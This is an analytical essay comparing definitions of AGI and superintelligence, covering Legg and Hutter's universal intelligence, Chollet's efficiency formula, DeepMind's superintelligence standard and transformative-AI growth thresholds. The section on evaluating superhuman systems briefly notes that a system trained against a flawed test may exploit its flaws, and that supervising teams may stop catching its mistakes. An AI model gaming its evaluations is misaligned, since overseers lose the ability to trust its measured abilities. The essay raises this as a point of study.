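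The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects the simple rule will do well under their weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as grounds for the intelligence formula. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, competence in nursing adds almost nothing to the score because describing a hospital ward would take an enormous program, while competence at tiny number games adds a lot.

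The same effect puts Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, below a very basic learner in Legg and Hutter's ranking. The learner keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, repeats the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. Suppose that describing chess takes 500 bits. Perfect chess then adds at most 2^(−500) to Deep Blue's score, a number with 150 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. If the learner earns 0.1 more reward than Deep Blue in a single 10-bit environment, it gains about 0.0001, which is vastly more. Legg and Hutter add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

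Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that produces a given result and the sum has infinitely many terms. The ranking of two agents can also change with the choice of reference computer, though Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly capable agents and simple reference computers. They suggest estimating the score by generating random programs, running the agent in the environments those programs describe and weighting the results. They would also replace K with a measure that accounts for a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) work on such an estimate in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and warn that building a practical test is not straightforward.

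Even with a good estimate, we might not be able to tell whether a system is an AGI, because no one knows how people would score. Legg and Hutter think people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. It does favour agents that learn from little data, because an agent that needs many attempts to find a good policy may lose reward in the meantime.

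Deciding what to score is also difficult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, discusses AIXI, the theoretical agent that would achieve the highest possible Υ. The paper argues that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's design and training procedure together, judged over a whole lifetime of learning. Comparing AIXI with a finished model would be fair only if AIXI had first received the same training data.

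### Chollet: skill gained from limited information

Chollet rejects the attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. People are not universal learners. They find short routes between points on a map very well, but do badly when asked for the longest route, and they are effectively unable to solve puzzles in four dimensions. He compares general intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, far more than human bodies evolved for, but that fitness is no help on the surface of Venus. He would therefore state the range of tasks first, and measure how efficiently a system gains skill within it:

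I = average, over tasks T in the scope, of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]. The sum runs over every course of training C that brings the system up to the required skill.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Intelligence of the system over the chosen scope |
| T | One task in the scope |
| ω (omega) | How much we value success at the task |
| θ (theta) | The level of skill that counts as solving it |
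| C | One possible course of training: situations, responses and feedback |
| p(C) | The probability that the system receives this course |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty: how far the test goes beyond the practice and the system's starting knowledge |
| P | Priors: how much of the solution the system has at the start |
| E | Experience: how much relevant new information it receives in training |

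A second version of the formula uses the highest skill the system can reach in place of a fixed level.

Chollet measures the last three quantities with the lengths of programs. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and H(S) its length. H(S | x) is the length still needed when x is available for free. Then

P = [H(S) − H(S | start)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | practice, start) / H(S)

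E = Σ [H(S | state) − H(S | state, data)] / H(S), summed over the steps of training.

In these formulas "start" is the system before training and "practice" is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. For each step, "state" is the system as it then stands and "data" is what it receives. (Chollet's text describes GD as the fraction of the solution that the practice program explains, but his formula gives the fraction it leaves unexplained.)

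An example in the paper shows why success in practice may not be enough. A program is given two points on a line, −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. The shortest rule that fits is "true above zero". The next point, −0.1, is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

Suppose two systems both learn a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The first starts with 100 of those bits and receives 300 in training, leaving 600 unexplained. Its ratio is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second starts with 600 bits because its developer built most of the answer in. It also receives 300 in training, leaving 100 unexplained, so its ratio is 0.1 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.11. Both reach the same skill, but the first scores more than thirteen times as high. If the first system succeeded under only half of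 the courses of training it was likely to receive, its score would fall by half, to 0.75.

If a fast learner has absorbed everything useful after ten of a hundred lessons, the other ninety add no experience to the denominator, whereas all hundred count for a slow learner that still needs them.

Like Υ, the formula depends on lengths that nobody can calculate in general. Chollet says that its main value is to change how researchers think about evaluation. He would compare systems only on tasks that all of them can learn, by how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. He would also state the innate knowledge that the test assumes and keep it close to what people are born with, such as the ideas that objects persist, that some things act towards goals, and that small quantities can be added. Such a test would contain no words, arrows or chess. ARC is Chollet's attempt to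 build one. Its puzzles are coloured grids in which the solver has to work out an unstated rule from a few examples.

Priors and experience are hard to account for in language models. The text a model learned from the internet counts as priors if we treat the finished model as the starting system, but as experience if we start from the untrained network. Either way, the text adds to the denominator, but a researcher can rarely tell how much of it was relevant to a particular task.

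The formula leaves out computing cost, time and energy, though Chollet says researchers could add them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than a factor of 1,000, and presents this as support for his approach. But its evidence compares cost with performance, and a system could be cheap to run after training on a vast amount of data. The finding therefore shows that accuracy alone is a poor summary, but not which system learned the most from the least information.

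Chollet also assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts each new task from the same blank state. His formula therefore doesn't measure whether learning from earlier tasks helps with later ones, although he notes that it could be extended to do so. *Continual-ARC* (2026) identifies the same limitation in the ARC puzzles, which measure learning only within a single episode. It proposes a long stream of such puzzles, including fresh versions of earlier ones, so that testers can see whether a system has kept a skill and whether that skill helps with puzzles it has never seen.

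*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the concern that tests of this kind may measure talent for only one class of abstract puzzle. A system could be quick at grid puzzles but slow to learn bookkeeping. Measuring learning across many kinds of work would address this, but ordinary work depends on language and acquired knowledge, which Chollet excluded to keep the comparison fair.

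### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-written by neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, keeps the emphasis on learning but drops the word "general". It defines Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. The paper measures SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

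They arrive at this by sorting existing definitions by task range and by whether they concern learning or performance. The tasks may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important part of what humans can do. They then require that a goal be achievable, consistent and measurable. They think Legg and Hutter's definition is unachievable because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. Chollet's is the closest to their own, but they call it inconsistent because it describes an ability as general when it is general only in a limited sense. OpenAI's is not measurable because testers would have to check an ever-growing set of jobs.

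Their main evidence against human generality is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. He is good at chess only by human standards, since a modern program that is fairly easy to write would beat him soundly. They argue that people adapt very well to the tasks that evolution made important, but that people cannot see how many other tasks there are.

They also expect specialists to outperform generalists. A system that spreads limited resources over many unrelated tasks will usually do worse at each than a system that concentrates on one, so folding proteins and folding laundry should be left to different AIs. This can still fit a definition that covers every human task if one learning method can produce many specialists, as one school can train both surveyors and pharmacists.

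The speed measure is less clear than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. Suppose a system learns to read X-rays in two days from ten million images, while a trainee takes four years and sees fifty thousand. The system learned much faster, but the trainee needed far less data and would probably come out ahead by Chollet's standard if both reached the same accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency and realistic limits on resources, but do not say how to weigh hours against examples. They also leave the meaning of "utility" open, though it determines which tasks outside the human range count. Confirming that a system can learn any task humans can do would require testing it on a large sample of those tasks, so their definition has some of the same problems they find in OpenAI's.

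### Eighty jobs today, or one more every week

A simple example shows how much the argument depends on time. In an economy with 100 jobs, system A can do 80 and never learns another. System B can do only 20 of those 80 at first, but learns one more job each week. B draws level with A after 60 weeks, then overtakes it, and can do all 100 jobs after 80 weeks.

On the first day, A is far ahead under a performance definition, but B may already rank higher under a learning definition. Someone who needs work done this year should choose A. Even someone with a longer view might hesitate, because A does more work each week until B catches up. If every job is worth the same, B's total output since the start passes A's only after about 160 weeks, or three years.

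Small changes to the assumptions move the date or reverse the result.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The buyer will replace the system after 52 weeks | A stays ahead, since B has reached only 72 jobs |
| B can learn only 50 of the 80 jobs it lacks | B stops at 70 and never catches up |
| B forgets 2 per cent of its jobs each week | B levels off at about 50 |
| A's developer adds one job a week | A reaches 100 after 20 weeks; B catches up only after 80 |
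| Each week 1 per cent of jobs change so much that old skills fail | The systems draw level after about 47 weeks, at about 50 jobs each |
| The 20 jobs A cannot do pay half of all wages, and B learns them first | B matches A by wages after 15 weeks |

Forgetting matters as much as the speed of learning. If B learns one new job a week, it can pass A's 80 jobs only if it forgets less than 1.25 per cent of its jobs each week. At 1.25 per cent, B would be forgetting jobs as fast as it learned them by the time it knew 80. A system that learns quickly but forgets too much can therefore stay permanently behind one that learns nothing.

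The developer's updates raise a different problem. A does not learn, but A and its developer together do, so whether the system learns depends on whether we count the developer as part of it. A customer who gets a better version every month may not care about the distinction. It matters more to the developer, who has to pay for the people, data and computing that each new job requires. It also matters for any job the developer has never heard of, because the developer would not know to update A for it.

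### Objections

Some critics doubt that general learning ability can exist at all. David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem shows that any two optimisation methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is given equal weight. For example, among all possible sequences of coin tosses that begin with three heads, exactly half continue with a tail, so a method that always predicts another head does no better on average than one that always predicts a tail. A learner can beat chance only if it makes assumptions about the problems it will meet, and those assumptions will be wrong for some problems.

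The theorem rules out a learner that is best at everything. Legg and Hutter reply that it does not apply to their measure, because they give simple environments more weight. Chollet accepts that a learner needs assumptions about the world and calls them the source of human learning ability. The world has stable objects, repeated causes and other people, and a learner that expects them can learn many different things. Humans are evidence of this, since the same kind of brain can learn both plumbing and law.

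Goldfeder and colleagues report a bolder reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who said that critics confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. This is a fair objection to the claim about brains, but it does little to weaken a definition of AGI, which requires a system to learn the kinds of work people do, not every computable function.

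An employer might object that learning does not matter. Patients benefit from a correct diagnosis whether the system worked out the method last week or memorised it in training, and a cyberattack does the same damage either way. Legg and Hutter take this view in their reply to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. They say they would not care how the machine worked if it really succeeded in a wide range of environments.

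The best argument for measuring learning ability is that it helps to predict how a system will perform on tasks no one has tested. Sutskever described a model that fixes one programming error by introducing another, then fixes the second by bringing back the first, although models like it do well on difficult tests. He suspects that companies choose training exercises with the tests in mind. If so, the scores overstate what the system can do elsewhere, and a measure of how it handles unfamiliar work would be a better guide. But a safety inspector who wants to know what a system can do now still needs to measure its present skills.

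"Learns as well as a person" is itself a milestone, which is another problem with Altman's remark that the meta-skill of learning matters more than any milestone. Someone has to decide which person, which jobs, how much instruction and how good the result must be. Applying the OpenAI charter's definition of AGI requires the same choices. Chollet treats general intelligence as a spectrum, but says that anyone who tries to build it must choose a range of tasks and a threshold within that range. Genewein and colleagues also treat intelligence as a continuum, so they see no need for a precise line between AGI and superintelligence.

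A learning threshold is still a milestone, but it goes out of date more slowly. Suppose a system must learn a randomly chosen job to a normal level in the time a typical recruit takes, with the same instruction. Examiners could apply that standard in 2018 or 2040 without rewriting it, even if few of the jobs were the same.

The hardest objection to the learning view is that a system with enough skills might never need to learn on the job. Genewein and colleagues give this objection some theoretical support. On a fixed set of tests, they write, a large trained model may outperform even AIXI. As the set grows broader, AIXI must eventually do better, if it has received the same training data. But the set might have to be very broad before that happens, and the guarantee doesn't establish whether the human economy is broad enough.

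In the 100-job example, the answer depends on how many jobs system A can do at the start, how fast the jobs change and how often A is retrained. If A can do all 100 at the start, B cannot overtake it unless the jobs change. If 1 per cent of jobs change each week and A gets no updates, it can do only about 59 of them after a year. If its developer retrains it on everything every 13 weeks, it never falls below about 88. Frequent updates could then replace most learning on the job.

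Updates cannot easily supply knowledge that never reaches the developer, such as why one customer always pays late or which of a factory's machines overheats in August. A company may refuse to share such details, and some exist only in the memories of its staff. People pick them up in their first months at work. Saved notes would help only with details someone had written down. A fixed set of skills, however large, will not be enough for jobs whose value lies mostly in this kind of knowledge. But a system that never learns after its release could still do a great deal of the world's work if most of the value lies in standard methods that every firm shares.

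## Superintelligence as surpassing all of humanity

Whether a system counts as a superintelligence depends on whom we compare it with, regardless of whether it learns each job as needed or knows them all on release. The gap between outperforming the most intelligent individual and outperforming all of humanity combined depends largely on how much people gain by working together.

### From the cleverest person to virtually every field

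In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) proposed terms for the lower end of the scale. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Only AI++ is superintelligence in his terms.

Chalmers compares AI++ only with an individual human, but a big enough gap in intelligence makes numbers irrelevant. A million mice are no better at algebra than one mouse. If an AI++ really were as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, eight billion people would probably do little better against it than one, so it would surpass all humanity. An AI+ might not, because a system slightly cleverer than the cleverest person could easily do worse than a good university department.

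Chalmers assumes, for simplicity, that a single measure can rank any two systems by intelligence, though he acknowledges that some people would deny this. He judges intelligence by outward behaviour and does not count speed, so doubling a system's speed with no other relevant change does not make it more intelligent.

Surpassing the most intelligent person is different from surpassing the best person at each task, because the most intelligent person alive is unlikely to be the best at chess, heart surgery and Portuguese poetry. The top level of Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI requires a system to outperform every human, so it must surpass the best person in each field.

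Bostrom's definition requires a system to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains, but does not specify which humans. In a 1998 article, he compared superintelligence with the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because they are bad at some things any individual can do, such as holding a conversation. His standard is therefore close to outperforming the human champion in each field, but it requires a much larger margin.

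Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, a working year of 2,000 hours would take two hours. Hardware leaves room for large gains in speed, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. However, a neuron firing and a processor cycle are not equivalent steps of thought. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than chimpanzees and not just quicker.

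Chalmers would not count the first form as superintelligence, because only its speed is superhuman. Bostrom counts all three and argues that any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. At first, though, a fast mind would be better at long chains of reasoning, and a collective would be better at work that can be divided into many parts.

### Google DeepMind's standard

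Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They chose groups partly because a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and they wanted to avoid arguing about whether that is an individual or a group. The human benchmark is the best result that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the entire population could achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the best size. A system might therefore have to beat a lone genius at writing novels and a team of 5,000 engineers at designing aircraft.

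Their paper, published in June 2026 and since revised, also gives a concrete version. At a minimum, a superintelligence must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, using the technology and recorded knowledge available in 2010. It must also do the same tasks in about a tenth of the time or less. A group of this size is comparable to a specialised research field or a large corporation.

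With 20,000 experts, the human side would put in 200,000 person-years of work, or about 400 million hours. The system would have one year to do better, so it would have to work at least as fast as 200,000 experts. Even that understates the requirement, because the hypothetical group is well coordinated, while real researchers duplicate experiments, compete for credit, and sometimes keep results to themselves.

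The factor of ten can't apply literally to every task. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the fundamental limits on a superintelligence, since an experiment that nobody can simulate accurately has to be run in real time. If experts need eight years to see whether a drug prevents dementia, no system can run the same trial in ten months, though it might find another way to get the answer. Altman made a similar point about physics in an August 2025 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram. He guessed that big progress would require new machines and experiments as well as harder thinking about existing data (transcript in The Singju Post, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next*, 2025).

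Some tasks also have a ceiling that humans can already reach. A competent child can always draw at noughts and crosses, so no superintelligence could reliably beat one. The word "virtually" in the definition has to allow for such exceptions.

### Why the date is 2010

Any standard based on human performance rises as people get better tools. A structural engineer with a computer can analyse a bridge that would have been too complex for the same engineer with a slide rule. If AI were always compared with current experts using current tools, every advance in AI would also improve the human performance it had to surpass. In the extreme case that Genewein and colleagues describe, no system could ever qualify as superintelligent, because people could reach superintelligent performance on any task by first building a superintelligence and then asking it to do the task.

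Fixing the technology at its 2010 level removes most of this difficulty. Experts then had search engines and supercomputers, but no large language models. Genewein and colleagues note that ten years would not be enough for the group to build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

The group could still build a good deal in that time. Neural networks had few practical uses in 2010, but by 2020 the real field of AI had produced AlphaGo and a version of AlphaFold that predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Twenty thousand coordinated experts who started on protein shapes in 2010 might well have produced something similar. The human side of the comparison is therefore stronger than "people without AI", by an amount that depends on the problem.

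Genewein and colleagues considered another definition that needs no date, "human obsolescence", under which a system is a superintelligence if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. Suppose that on a very broad test the people score 20 alone, the system scores 95 alone, and together they score 99. The system far outperforms the people but does not meet the definition, because the people still add four points.

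This is a higher bar, and it could be much higher if people can keep using AI to extend their own abilities. Genewein and colleagues rejected it partly for that reason and partly because the name is misleading. Even if the system could do all the thinking that people can, someone would still have to direct it towards results people find useful. In his September 2025 interview with the German newspaper *Die Welt*, Altman made the related point that people would still have to work out what to do and what others want (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

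The numbers in the DeepMind standard, tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, are illustrative. The paper's summary uses thousands of experts working for years. Genewein and colleagues also accept that a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, since no person is an expert in everything. They place such a system between AGI and ASI but don't name it.

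### How much a group adds

The number of people in the comparison can matter far more than how good each of them is. Suppose a problem is hard enough that each person who tries it has a 1 per cent chance of solving it, and that one person's failure tells us nothing about the next person's chances. If p is each person's chance and n is the number of people, the chance that at least one succeeds is

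P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1,000 people each have an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996 per cent. A system twice as likely to succeed as each person has a 2 per cent chance, so it is better than every member of the group but far less likely to succeed than the group as a whole. A group of 69 people is enough for a better than even chance.

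The effect is larger for humanity as a whole. If each of eight billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of having a particular idea, there is a 99.97 per cent chance that at least one of them will have it. A system a million times more likely than any one person to have the idea would have a one-in-a-thousand chance.

With a 2 per cent chance of success each time, the system would need about 500 independent attempts to match the 1,000 people. But both calculations assume independence, which is rare in practice. A patient in medieval Europe would have gained little from consulting a thousand physicians, because nearly all of them had learned the same mistaken theory of disease.

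To see how much this matters, suppose there is some chance that everyone in the group lacks knowledge needed to solve the problem, so none of them can. Each person's overall chance of solving it stays at 1 per cent in every row below.

| Chance that a shared gap defeats everyone | Each person's chance if it does not | Chance that someone among 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 99.996% |
| 50% | 2% | 50% |
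| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 99% | 100% | 1% |

In the fourth row, the system with a 2 per cent chance is as likely to succeed as the group, and in the last row it is twice as likely. A group of people who all think alike is only slightly more likely to succeed than any one of them. Genewein and colleagues name diversity, which comes from specialisation, and working in parallel as the two main sources of group intelligence in human organisations.

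Copies of one model also share gaps because they have the same parameters and learned from the same data, so 500 attempts may all miss the same thing. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of near-identical language models can gain from working together.

A group also has to recognise the right answer once someone has found it. Of the 1,000 people, ten on average will be right and 990 wrong. If they are looking for the combination of a safe, the wrong answers hardly matter, because anyone can try each one on the dial. If they are choosing a plan to revive a declining town, nobody can check the plans in advance, and picking one at random brings the chance of success back down to 1 per cent. Imperfect checking gives a result in between. If reviewers accept all ten good plans and 1 per cent of the bad ones, about half their shortlist will be good.

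Coordination and steps that must be done in order also limit how much faster a large group can work than one person. Suppose a job would take one person 100 weeks, and 20 of those weeks consist of steps that must follow one another. A thousand people can share the other 80 weeks of work, but they still need just over 20 weeks, not counting meetings, and adding more people can't bring the total below 20. A single system that works ten times as fast as a person finishes in ten weeks. On this kind of work, a speed superintelligence could surpass humanity without being any wiser than one competent employee.

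The large group also has more trouble communicating. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs, far too many for everyone to talk to everyone else, so organisations pass information through layers of managers and lose detail at each layer. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems could avoid some of this loss because they exchange information so quickly. An AI chief executive might almost literally talk to every employee. They also warn that larger groups of AI systems need more coordination, which might quickly lead to diminishing returns.

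### What "all of humanity put together" could mean

Altman has continued to use the standard from the 2022 conversation alongside others. *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, a commentary on a podcast from July 2025, quotes him wondering what finish line the AI companies are racing towards. He suggests a system that can do its own AI research, or one "smarter than all of humans put together". The second phrase could have at least three meanings, and a system could satisfy one without coming close to the others.

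Surpassing all of humanity might mean beating the best individual at every task. This is the easiest version to test, because many fields identify their best people through championships, prizes or records. Testers can compare the system with the best person at each of a broad sample of tasks, and reject the claim if it loses to any of them. But this barely compares the system with humanity "together", since it could beat every champion and still be unable to do what an ordinary aerospace company does.

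Another way to measure humanity's ability is to add up everyone's separate output. Altman seemed to have this in mind at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, when he said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them (*Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). He was comparing all data centres with all people, so no single system has to be especially clever. Eight billion digital copies of a median worker would roughly match humanity's total.

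Machines passed humanity's total output long ago on narrow measures such as arithmetic. If everyone alive did one addition a second, they would do eight billion a second, while a modern graphics chip does trillions. Measuring total output across all kinds of work would require a common unit for legal advice, bedtime stories and theorems, and nobody has one. Hours of human work might serve for routine tasks, but they would be useless for a problem that people working separately could never solve, however long they worked.

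The third possibility, humanity's best coordinated effort, is the strongest and probably the closest to what most people understand by the phrase. It can't be tested directly, because eight billion people have never worked on one problem and there is no second humanity to serve as a control group. Testing even the smaller DeepMind version would require employing tens of thousands of experts for ten years without access to anything invented since 2010.

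Indirect evidence is possible because large groups of people have already spent decades on many problems. If a system solved most of the long-standing problems in medicine, engineering and economics in a year, researchers could compare its results with that past work instead of hiring a control group. The clearest cases are in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch, many of them formalised in this way.

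Such evidence has two weaknesses. Real research fields were never as well organised as the hypothetical group, and a list of unsolved problems contains only those that people failed to solve, which biases the comparison against people. Adding problems that people did solve would make the list fairer, but a modern system would probably have been trained on the solutions.

### Altman's later tests

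Altman has also proposed several tests that are much easier to meet. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* quotes him as saying that a system unable to add significantly to scientific knowledge is not a superintelligence. This test can only rule systems out, since thousands of human scientists add significantly to knowledge every year and none of them is a superintelligence.

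His remark to *Die Welt* about discoveries that humans cannot make on their own was closer to a positive test, but "cannot" is hard to establish, because somebody might have made the same discovery a year later. The test is also too broad, since it can include computers that nobody considers superintelligent. In 1976 two mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer check more cases than anyone could reasonably have checked by hand.

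He gave Abram a more specific test in the interview that The Singju Post transcribed. He said it would feel like superintelligence to him if one system could do better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and also run the company better than he could. This compares the system with a group of specialists in one field and with one man. OpenAI could test the research part fairly well by letting the system choose the experiments for part of the company's computing budget and the researchers choose for the rest, then comparing the results after a year. Testing whether the system runs the company better is harder, since there is only one OpenAI and a good year might be luck.

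Altman offered a "candidate definition" of superintelligence on the Big Technology Podcast, as reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. A superintelligence would do a better job as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could "even with the assistance of AI". The last phrase makes the definition much more demanding and brings it close to the human obsolescence test that Genewein and colleagues set aside. If the person's assistant is the same system, the person can match it by following all its advice, so the system can do better only if people make its decisions worse when they overrule it. Chess has roughly reached this point, since a grandmaster who rejects a top program's move usually picks a weaker one. It is not known whether the same could be true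 of running a country, where much of the job is also keeping the consent of its people.

By February 2026 Altman's description of superintelligence no longer included the condition about assistance. Fortune (2026) quotes him telling the summit in New Delhi that superintelligence would at some point be better at running a major company than any executive, "certainly me". Outlook Business' *By 2028 More of the World's Intellectual Capacity Could Reside* reports that his other example was outperforming top scientists. He thought early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. Both examples compare a system with the best individuals in particular jobs, while his remark about data centres in the same speech compares all machines with all people. None of these comparisons requires a system to surpass humanity's best coordinated effort.

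### Is such a high bar useful?

One objection to this threshold is that people cannot tell when a system has crossed it. Above human level, examiners may not know the right answers, and a system trained against a flawed test may learn to exploit the flaws. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem and say nobody yet knows how to measure general intelligence in the superhuman range with a practical, finite set of tests. Their own definition is therefore hard to apply. Practical results, such as a working vaccine or a bridge that stays up, provide some evidence, but only in fields that produce them.

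A more serious objection is that the bar has little to do with danger. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI effort that found nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each could give someone already using a computer more control over it than they should have. The AI also confirmed the weaknesses and drafted repairs. An attacker could use an AI to find such weaknesses even if it didn't surpass humanity at law or poetry. A government that waited for superintelligence in the DeepMind sense before acting would have ignored this and many similar risks. The choice of bar also affects what would be prohibited by the ban on developing superintelligence that a public statement called for in October 2025.

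This is a good reason not to use the bar as a safety threshold, but Genewein and colleagues designed it for discussing how AI might develop after AGI. That discussion requires a clear difference between AGI and superintelligence. The first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because current systems are. If superintelligence meant only a little more than that, the two terms would describe nearly the same systems.

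The high threshold also reflects how much people achieve by working together. No individual could make a mobile phone from raw materials or stop an epidemic. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases that whole research fields have failed to cure is expecting it to outperform those fields, and a system that is only better than each individual researcher might not be able to.

The same is true of supervision. When a system is cleverer than any one inspector, a large team with different specialities may still catch its mistakes. Once it can outperform the best-organised groups, adding more inspectors may no longer help. A standard based on individuals, such as AI+, can't identify that point. The DeepMind bar comes closer, but its experts have only the technology of 2010, whereas real inspectors would have the latest AI tools. A smaller team today could therefore still match a system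 that outperforms 20,000 experts of 2010. To find out whether people could still usefully check a system's work, we would have to compare the system alone with the system and its inspectors together, which is much closer to the human obsolescence test.

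## Defining AI by its effects, and the case against thresholds

Comparing AI with people requires choosing which people, whether a median adult, a champion or 20,000 experts. The term transformative AI avoids that choice by describing the AI's effect on society. Holden Karnofsky adopted it at Open Philanthropy when the organisation was planning to make AI a major priority for its grants. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he wrote that a funder wants to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply, so he set aside questions such as whether a machine could be conscious. He also saw many routes to an enormous change, some of which did not require a machine with most of the abilities of a human brain. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly objects that the terms AGI and "human-level AI" imply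 that most of our concern should go to systems that are human-like or very general.

Karnofsky's short definition requires only that AI cause a change on the scale of those two revolutions, the agricultural and the industrial, or a larger one. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a longer definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a transition.
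- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weapon might be.

The item about jobs and wages is a performance definition and hardly concerns effects. It is similar to the definition in OpenAI's charter, except that it includes cost and uses the list of jobs as it stood on a particular date. Karnofsky accepted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. But a funder has to act before the transition, when the only evidence is what systems can do.

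Many readers took "transformative AI" to mean something much smaller than intended, such as the "fourth industrial revolution" that business writers discuss. Luke Muehlhauser tried to correct this in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* by charting six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. He added that a forecast for a given year meant only that the full impact might be more or less locked in by then, even if it had not yet happened. That makes the forecast hard to check, because an observer that year would have to judge which later changes had already become inevitable.

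### Growth thresholds and the virtual professional

In an interview with Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy, described transformative AI in measurable terms. She said it was software that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

At a constant annual growth rate g, the number of years an economy takes to double is

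T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

At 3 per cent growth, T is about 23.4 years, and at 30 per cent it is about 2.6 years. Writers on "explosive growth" often use 30 per cent as their threshold, which is close to Cotra's figure of about 32 per cent. The table shows the size of an economy that starts at 100.

| Years from the start | 3% annual growth | 30% annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 130 |
| 5 | 116 | 371 |
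| 10 | 134 | 1,379 |
| 25 | 209 | about 70,600 |

This is far faster than anything in the industrial revolution. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, note in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that growth in that period averaged less than 3 per cent a year. The industrial revolution is comparable only in relative terms, because it also raised growth to many times its earlier rate.

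A much smaller acceleration could still transform society. If AI raised annual growth from 3 to 6 per cent for a century, the economy would end up about 340 times its original size instead of 19 times. Karnofsky's definition could easily include this, but Cotra's threshold would not. The threshold has to apply to the whole world for several years, because a single country can grow very quickly for other reasons, as Guyana did in 2022, when offshore oil helped its economy grow by more than 60 per cent. Growth figures would also miss one of Karnofsky's examples. A government that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove could transform its society without raising output.

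Growth statistics are also available only after the growth has happened, so Cotra described a system that she thought would cause such growth. She called it a "virtual professional", which AISafety.info explains as a program that can do most remote jobs. She told Filan that it would do the range of work a person can do remotely about as well, quickly and cheaply as a human worker. She considered this sufficient but not quite necessary for transformative AI, since a transformative system could be far better than people at some tasks and unable to do others.

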